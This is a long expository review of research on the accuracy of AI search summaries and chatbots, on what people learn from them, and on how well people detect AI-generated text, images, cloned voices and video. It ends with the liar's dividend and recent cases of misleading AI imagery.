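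A persuasive check can also mislead. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment in which people judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict of "true", "false" or "unsure" on each headline, and these verdicts could make people trust accurate headlines less. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but the risk remains whenever a chatbot labels a true claim false or says it is unsure. On X, where about half the posts people ask about may be true, such errors could do as much harm as failing to catch a falsehood.

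## How accurate AI answers are, and how well users do with them

An AI answer can be inadequate even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a parent asks Google whether to call a doctor about a child who has bumped their head. The AI summary might give wrong advice, give good advice but cite a page that doesn't contain it, or give correct, well-sourced advice but leave out the symptoms that mean the child should go to hospital. Auditors count these failures differently, which is one reason their headline figures range from a few per cent of claims to almost half of all answers.

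### Whether the cited pages support the answer

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

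| What the cited pages showed | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| One states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| They support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| None mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| One contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
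| They disagree with one another | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding, which is the share of claims that the cited pages didn't back. Some of these claims may still be true. For example, AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets. The share of claims that the cited pages contradicted, 2.7%, is the closest measure of false statements here, although a cited page can also be wrong.

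The 11.0% figure is probably too high, even as a measure of unsupported claims. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the links, so they may have marked a claim as unsupported when a YouTube video supported it. If every claim marked as unsupported in a summary that cited such a site had support, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. They also wrongly marked some weather forecasts as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers read them.

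The problems were concentrated in some of the summaries. In 41.9% of them every claim had support, while in 2.7% fewer than half did.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support for health answers. In September 2026 they searched Google using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations for testing AI. Google showed an AI summary for 96.4% of them. The researchers used software to compare each linked statement with the page it cited. After correcting for the software's strictness, they estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of linked statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no link made up 20.8% of all statements. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice appeared on none of the cited pages.

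The two audits' results differ partly because they had different standards for support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages linked to that particular statement. The audits also used different searches. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and most were four words or fewer. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, which is long for a Google search, but the main conclusions held when the researchers looked only at the shorter questions.

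Summaries with well-supported statements were no more accurate or complete by physicians' standards than the rest (the correlation was 0.01), and summaries with no links scored about as well as those with links. Users who confirm that a link supports a statement therefore learn little about the quality of the whole answer. A possible explanation is that Google's model writes mostly from its training and finds matching pages afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test this.

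### Errors and omissions

Physicians had written a marking scheme for each HealthBench question, listing what a good answer should include and which claims it should avoid. Agnoli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 grade Google's summaries against these schemes. In a test on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

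The summaries scored 54.2% for accuracy, but 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. They did worse on the 2,065 questions for which physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims in advance, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one of the claims.

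The summaries did well in emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. They scored low for completeness partly because they are short and OpenAI designed the marking schemes for slightly longer replies. But a person who reads only the summary still misses whatever it omits. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of AI summaries left out basic medical safeguards.

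Missing context can also leave a reader believing something false. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive political questions. But several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it, so a reader in Scotland could read a correct account of the English rules and think it applied to them. The chatbots also sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current.

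The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested language models on questions about government services and found that they were generally accurate but gave some answers that were seriously wrong. Some models also buried the facts in unrelated detail, but forcing models to be concise made them less accurate.

### News answers

The best-known figures on AI answers about news are more than a year old. In December 2024, BBC journalists graded four AI assistants' answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended the test to 18 countries and 14 languages for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini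 and Perplexity.

In this larger test, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. According to the EBU (2025), Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The researchers saw some improvement since the first BBC test, though they couldn't compare the two sets of results directly.

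The EBU was still using these figures at a UN event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Companies have updated their assistants since the figures were collected, so the figures are a poor guide to what people get today. Users still notice mistakes, though. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew in August 2026 that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Nobody checked whether these users were right, and they couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

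### How ordinary search compares

People who avoid AI answers may find worse information elsewhere. In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots and four search engines on foreign propaganda. All ten got the same 30 questions, so their results can be compared. For each of 15 false stories, one question asked neutrally whether something had happened, and the other assumed the story was true and asked why.

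*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The scoring was lenient on search, because a results page passed if one relevant link on it avoided repeating the falsehood, even though a user might have clicked a different link. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have counted against search because some of the stories were Russian propaganda. The test used only 15 stories, so the gap could easily be different in another test.

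Chatbots debunked the stories outright about three-quarters of the time, and most of their other answers were muddled rather than plainly wrong. Meta AI, for instance, credited a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its caveat that it couldn't confirm the numbers appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

The AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries appeared for all but three of the questions and debunked the story most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed, so Bing users would probably have done better to skip the summary and use the links.

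Chatbots' accuracy also depends on whether someone has published the facts. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which AI models rejected 93% of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the false stories that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

Other studies compare the quality of the sources rather than the answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in Google's summaries averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health. The summaries tended to cite commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the top five ordinary results included more academic and government health sites. The pages cited in the summaries scored slightly lower on four of six quality criteria.

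These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies compared AI answers with different kinds of search results. For trending searches, 41% of first-page results came from social media and other sites where users post content, which lowered the average for ordinary search. The health audit left out video results and couldn't process social media threads. Google has also long applied strict ranking standards to health, so its ordinary health results are harder to improve on.

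Neither audit graded the ordinary results for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the top five health pages would have earned more than 54.2% of the physicians' accuracy points, or how many of those points a person would have collected by skimming two pages and then stopping. Randomised studies get closer to an answer because they test what people know or decide after using each tool.

### What people know afterwards

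Chatbots and search engines have done about equally well on political facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 people in the UK. About 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

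The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. Participants rated how far they believed true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. On average, they came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the change was almost the same size with either tool. The AI Security Institute reports that this held for all four issues, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. Because these are averages, either tool may still have misled some people.

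Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar result in two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google. However, those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than the Google users.

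A chatbot may do better when it works from a reliable document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a digital voter guide. The chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. This was a demanding comparison, because the other group had a trustworthy guide rather than web search.

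People explain what they learned less well after using a chatbot than after searching the web. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants researched a topic with a language model or through web search and then wrote advice about it. Melumad says they could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked, as quoted in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Those who used a language model felt they had learned less. They also put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic.

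In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports.

The gap remained even when both groups saw the same core facts, so hallucination doesn't explain it. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the summary, which spares people the work of finding sources and fitting them together. Orchard and Lodoen had argued that this work matters but hadn't measured it, and these experiments give their argument some support. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone planning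 their own vegetable garden might ask a chatbot many more questions than the participants did.

The findings of the political trials and the advice experiments can both be correct. After reading a short summary, a person can recognise that a statement is true, but writing useful advice also requires remembering details and deciding which ones matter. Shallower knowledge may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether crime has risen.

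### Medical decisions with a chatbot

Decisions about health demand more than recognising facts, and in one trial the gap between what a model could do and what its users achieved was very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes this University of Oxford trial, which involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

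Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers assigned them at random to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant searching the web or relying on what they knew. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

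| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

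The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an assigned chatbot as for chatbot users. The groups didn't differ detectably in choosing a course of action, and only 43% of all responses were right, so most people using ordinary search also made the wrong decision. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The first drop in the table, from about 95% to 69% on average, happened because the model no longer had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people also asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer a model towards a single explanation.

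The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although the country wasn't central to the scenario. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when the model had named it. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so participants must have dropped it about half the time or more. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions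 at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The losses could build up so that a person makes the wrong decision even though the chatbot mentioned the right condition. For example, someone with a terrible headache might ask whether stress could be the cause but not mention that the pain began in a single instant. The chatbot lists tension headache and migraine, and adds that a very sudden headache can mean a bleed and needs emergency care. The person reads this as a routine warning, decides it's a migraine because that sounds familiar, and goes to bed instead of getting emergency care.

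### What stronger models can fix

The three models in the trial are now old, and a better one should avoid some of these failures. Contradictory advice for nearly identical symptoms is a fault in the model, and so is a list in which two of the three suggestions are wrong. If a chatbot gave fewer and better suggestions, with the most urgent first, people would have less sorting to do. A better model would also choose the right course of action more often than these did, which was only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario.

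A stronger model could also ask for the missing details, such as how quickly the headache began, but this helps only if the person answers correctly. It also requires a conversation, and a search summary generally has to work with whatever the person typed. Google's health summaries earned only 32.3% of the points for context awareness in the September 2026 audit, so missing information is still a problem in some of the most widely used AI answers.

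It is less clear that a better model would make people follow good advice, and medical expertise alone doesn't seem to ensure that they do. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians did not diagnose cases statistically significantly better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well by itself. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) takes this as evidence that how people get, interpret and use an answer matters as well as the model's knowledge. Physicians would know which symptoms to mention, so their difficulty was probably more in deciding when to accept the model's diagnosis over their own.

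Higher exam scores are not enough to show how much newer models help the public. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on questions like those in medical licensing exams, matched to the ten scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied less and only weakly predicted the participants' results. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a wide range of real users before release.

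## How people judge synthetic text, images, voices and video

The people in the Oxford trial knew they were talking to software, but people who come across synthetic media often don't know it is synthetic. On average, they are little better than chance at telling it from real media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants ("deepfakes" are realistic synthetic media). People answered correctly 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Text was hardest to judge, at 52%, and voices were easiest, at 62%, but the figure for voices comes from only eight results and has a margin of error from 38% to 83%.

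An average like this is a poor guide to any particular fake, because a lot depends on which software made it, who selected it and who is looking at it. Diel and colleagues also stopped searching for papers in October 2024, so their figures describe older generators.

### Text

Some people are very good at recognising AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read short non-fiction articles. Half the articles came from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote the other half, one for each published article, with the same title and subtitle.

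Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5. The other five often used these models for writing or editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. These five then read four more batches, including some articles from newer models and some that the researchers had reworded to hide their origin. By majority vote, they were right about 299 of 300 articles. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers they got wrong.

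The two groups relied on different cues. The inexperienced readers took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, though professional journalists use both. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but people make more mistakes. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

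Such knowledge goes out of date. One of the five treated informality as the sign of a human writer, and caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches. After OpenAI released o1-pro, the same reader caught 17% of its articles and none of those it had written to sound more human. Another frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary, did worse on articles by Claude, whose typical vocabulary was unfamiliar. The majority vote hid both failures, but most people read alone and have no group vote to correct their mistakes.

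The experiment also had only nine readers. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader in their first group and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The experiment therefore shows that some frequent chatbot users can recognise AI-generated text, but not how many can or whether using a chatbot taught them to.

Knowing a subject doesn't seem to be enough to tell AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI advice from expert advice. A psychologist can tell whether advice is sound, but sound advice may come from either source. In another test in the review, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

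Detection also depends on whether anyone has tried to hide the AI's involvement. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were good at identifying survey answers that participants had produced with a language model. The paper attributes this mostly to participants not trying to disguise the answers. People can try to disguise such answers by asking a chatbot for something shorter and less polished.

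*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes flatly that people can't recognise AI-written news, but its evidence is weak. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, which would leave fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements for human writing. The reported totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants each judging at least five texts would make more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318.

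### Still images

Recent experiments on images have produced even more conflicting results than those on text. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), more than 1,600 people each looked at 20 portraits, a mix of real photographs and images generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that their accuracy was 85.7% on the real photographs and 84.7% on the AI portraits. They were less accurate on ChatGPT-4o's portraits (80.4%) than on Imagen 3's (88.9%).

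But in a similar online test, reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54%. Much of the gap is probably because Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, pairing real photographs with carefully selected images from the generator Midjourney. Someone who wants to deceive people can also generate dozens of pictures and post the best, so Pavão's result may be the better guide to how well people spot deliberate fakes. The portrait result may also overstate people's ability, because all the real photographs in that test came from a single collection and some people may have learned to recognise its style.

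A newer generator doesn't always make a more convincing face. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but not in order of age. Before the experiment, the team had inspected 100 faces from each generator and recorded the visible faults. The table shows how often four of these faults appeared in the output of three generators:

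| Fault | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 21–50% | Never | Never |
| Hair merging into the skin | Over 50% | 21–50% | 1–20% |
| Skin that is too smooth | Never | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Strange patterns on the skin | Over 50% | Over 50% | Never |

Someone who learned in 2021 to check the teeth would find nothing wrong with a portrait from GPT-5. Smooth skin would have been useless as a cue in 2021, useful in 2024 and much less useful a year later. It can also mislead, because beauty filters smooth the skin in real photographs. People who keep following old advice may take good teeth as proof that a picture is real.

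Researchers' efforts to make people better at recognising fake faces have helped only to a limited extent. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled experiments that tested such efforts and found an average accuracy of 62.2%.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether people can tell if a voice belongs to a particular person and whether they can tell if it is human. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people from just two short recordings of each person.

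In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. The typical listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people who sounded alike. In the second test, 300 other listeners knew that some voices were AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Longer recordings and unscripted speech made this easier.

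*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) repeated the identity test on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures. Listeners thought that a clone and a real recording came from the same person 59% of the time, and that two real recordings of one person did 69% of the time. Because people aren't very good at matching real voices, the drop from the earlier 83% for clones is not very reassuring. If a call from a relative sounds slightly wrong, that is weak evidence of a clone, because real recordings often sound wrong too.

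Listeners didn't identify the speaker by name in 78% of the trials, so a relative's voice should be easier to judge, though familiarity may not help much. In an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

Scam calls seem especially hard to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 recordings of scam calls and got an average of 6 right. They could barely tell the AI voices from the human ones, and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They relied on emotion and manner of speaking, which voice generators increasingly reproduce. Participants who had learned about phishing (fake messages used to obtain passwords or money) still got more than half wrong.

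Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that 50 British listeners called clones human 58% of the time and real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from both sets of recordings. Listeners may do somewhat better with everyday speech, at least while clones lack convincing breaths.

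### Synthetic voices that people choose to hear

People also listen to synthetic voices on purpose. Google's NotebookLM, for example, turns a set of documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. The person who requested the podcast knows the hosts aren't real, so it is more useful to ask whether hearing information makes it seem more reliable than it is.

Lavan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a voice can sound artificial and still seem trustworthy. Besides clones, they tested voices that ElevenLabs had invented, of the kind that producers use to narrate audiobooks and podcasts. Listeners judged these voices to be human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real voices in the same test. But before anyone had mentioned AI, the same listeners had rated the invented voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much more dominant (58.1 against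 40.4).

Each recording was a single sentence from a passage about rainbows, which is very different from a half-hour podcast episode about a medical treatment. Podcasts are also harder to check than text. A reader can reread a sentence or open a link beside it, but a listener who is washing up has to stop, remember the claim and look it up. Few readers click links, so probably even fewer listeners check what they hear.

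### Video

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how people judge video. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched nine synthetic and nine real short clips of everyday scenes to do with health, the environment and entertainment. The researchers made the synthetic clips with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each to real footage of the same topic. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the synthetic clips and 63.5% of the real ones, an average of 62.5%.

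Other clips can be harder to judge. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Xue and colleagues report that these viewers judged about 60% of the clips correctly on average, but only 43% of those that software had generated from a written description alone. There were only six such clips, so the 43% figure depends heavily on which ones the researchers used.

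Xue and colleagues also asked people how well they expected to do. The average guess was 62%, almost exactly right, but the weakest quarter of participants overestimated their scores, expecting 59% and getting 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People barely knew which group they belonged to, and most thought they were better than average. Older participants did worse than younger ones without expecting to. People who used AI a lot did better, but not by as much as they thought.

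Overconfidence may affect what people share. People who were more confident than their accuracy justified were more willing to share a clip with family or friends if they thought it was real, and less willing if they thought it was AI. This is only a correlation, and participants answered the question about sharing just after deciding whether the clip was AI, a step most people skip before sharing.

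All of these clips were silent, whereas Sora 2 and Veo 3 can also produce speech and sound effects. Sound is another possible source of errors, but it may also make a clip feel more real. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes older experiments with fabricated political speeches, in which people were less accurate with a transcript than when they could hear or watch the speaker. Accuracy with the full video was 80% or more, according to Barrington and colleagues. But viewers knew these famous politicians' voices and mannerisms well, so the same accuracy should not be expected for clips of strangers made with current generators.

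To judge whether a video is real, people look for movements, lips or lighting that seem wrong. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a paper on deepfakes with sound, notes that earlier studies repeatedly found viewers relying on details that don't separate real from fake. One reason may be that people react to poor quality in general. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 333 Americans a lesson about viruses. Some saw it with a ghostly double image over the picture, made without AI, and found the lesson less credible. In a later experiment with 365 people, a rather crude deepfake of the presenter also reduced credibility, though it hardly affected what people learned.

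Distrusting whatever looks odd worked reasonably well when synthetic video looked worse than real video. Now a generator can produce a clean, steady shot, while a witness's video of a real explosion may be short and blurry, so a viewer could easily reject the real video.

People may also miss faults, such as a hand with six fingers, because they aren't looking for any. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that viewers' gaze depended on whether they thought a video was real, not on whether it was.

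### What a viewer's suspicion is worth

Most of these experiments show people about as many fakes as real items. Outside the laboratory the mix can be very different, and this changes what a suspicion is worth. Suppose that 10% of the clips in a person's feed are synthetic, and that this person is right 60% of the time about both kinds, which is close to what Xue and colleagues found. Out of 100 clips, 10 are synthetic, and the viewer flags 6 of them. The other 90 are real, and the viewer wrongly flags 36. That makes 42 flagged clips, of which 6 are synthetic:

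$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 14\%$$

When this viewer thinks a clip is AI, they are wrong about six times out of seven. Of the 58 clips they accept as real, 54 (93%) are real, only slightly better than the 90% they would get by accepting everything.

The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes of AI and human items. It also includes a reader who matches Russell's frequent users in the first batch, catching 93% of AI items and wrongly flagging 4% of human ones.

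| Share of items that are synthetic | Flagged items that really are synthetic: viewer who is right 60% of the time | Flagged items that really are synthetic: reader with 93% caught, 4% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 14% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |

When only one item in a hundred is synthetic, most of the items that even a skilled reader flags as synthetic are human-made. A teacher whose students rarely use AI should therefore be slow to accuse anyone, even if the teacher is good at spotting AI text.

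The true share of synthetic content online is uncertain. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert and one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiments, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If half of a feed were synthetic, even the weak viewer's suspicions would be right more often than not. The share must also vary greatly between, say, a news agency's website and an anonymous account that posts fifty videos a day, which is a good reason to look at where a clip came from before studying its pixels.

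### How people judge outside the laboratory

People scrolling through a feed, unlike participants in a study, aren't prompted to ask whether each clip is real, and much of the time they don't. Xue and colleagues point out that a video of a cat playing or someone cooking gives people little reason to wonder. When people do wonder, they tend to consider who posted the clip, whether it fits what they already believe, and what the comments say. Wegmann and colleagues note that popularity affects how credible people find deepfakes, and that people's feelings about the person shown can distort their judgement.

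*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) describes viewers drawing on what they know, as well as what they see and hear, by asking whether the person in a video was likely to have said those words. This test is sensible for outlandish fakes but fails when the fake is plausible, as it did when Neil saw the AI picture of Donald Trump running from police.

The same thing happens after disasters. On 26 August 2026, the day flooding struck Nepal, an account on X posted a video of water destroying a village street. The video was AI-generated, as the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported the next day in *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026), citing visible glitches and a detection tool that rated the clip 97.2% likely to be synthetic. Because the flood was real and the date was right, checking whether there had been a flood would have made the video seem more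 credible.

Someone who reposts an AI video can remove the best clue that it is AI. On 16 October 2026, somebody posted an AI video on Instagram of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing in a red dress, with notices that it was AI. Twelve days later an X account posted the same video with the words "OMG, this isn't AI", according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026). People who saw only the X version had to judge the video by how it looked and by a stranger's false claim.

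Comments can help here, because a single person who has seen the original can link to it. The young people in Hassoun's study relied on this "crowdsourcing credibility". But most early comments on a new clip come from people who know no more than anyone else. If they all assume the clip is real, a newcomer may take their agreement as confirmation, although nobody has checked.

### The French riots of October 2026

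On 17 October 2026, riots broke out in France, some of the country's worst urban unrest for years. Politicians abroad blamed immigration and Islamic extremism. Four days later President Emmanuel Macron, speaking to reporters in Qatar, accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives about the riots. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, reported that he didn't identify the images he meant. It argued that the public needed more than his assurance, since the violence was real and fabricated images could easily circulate alongside genuine recordings.

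Someone in France who had just seen a video of a burning car might want to know whether it was real, whether it showed these riots, and whether it was evidence of what caused them. Macron's remark gave them a reason to doubt the video, but no way to tell whether it was one of the fakes. The politicians abroad had discussed the cause without first addressing the other two questions, but even a genuine video of a burning car can't establish why the riots happened.

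That left people to judge by who was speaking. People who trusted Macron could now dismiss a real recording as AI, while those who distrusted him could take the remark as an attempt to hide the truth and become more inclined to believe a fake. He could have avoided both problems by naming a particular video and explaining how his government knew it was synthetic. Journalists could then have checked the claim, and he would not have cast doubt on other recordings.

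### The liar's dividend

Macron may well have been right that some of the images were AI-generated. But a politician can say the same about a recording they know to be real. The more people know about convincing fakes, the easier it becomes for someone to escape blame by calling real evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Kostas Vlachakis (2026), in the Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), describes genuine videos that people have dismissed as AI-generated, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A family suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about remarks he had made on the safety of its driving software. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that recordings of Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, saying it would let any famous person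 avoid responsibility for what they had said in public.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can sway voters by calling real scandals false. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about a real scandal and then read a made-up response from the politician involved. Some responses called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. Others called it false and urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

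When people had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among voters of both parties, and did so more than apologising or keeping silent. The denials had little effect when people had seen the scandal on video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The result for video was encouraging, but the experiments predate Sora 2 and Veo 3. At the time, a voter who believed the denial had to think that somebody had gone to great trouble to fake the video. Now anyone can make a clip by typing a description, and participants in the experiment by Xue and colleagues mistook more than a third of real clips for AI-generated ones. A politician caught on video today might therefore benefit more from a denial. Repeating the experiments with voters who have seen what current generators can do would test this.

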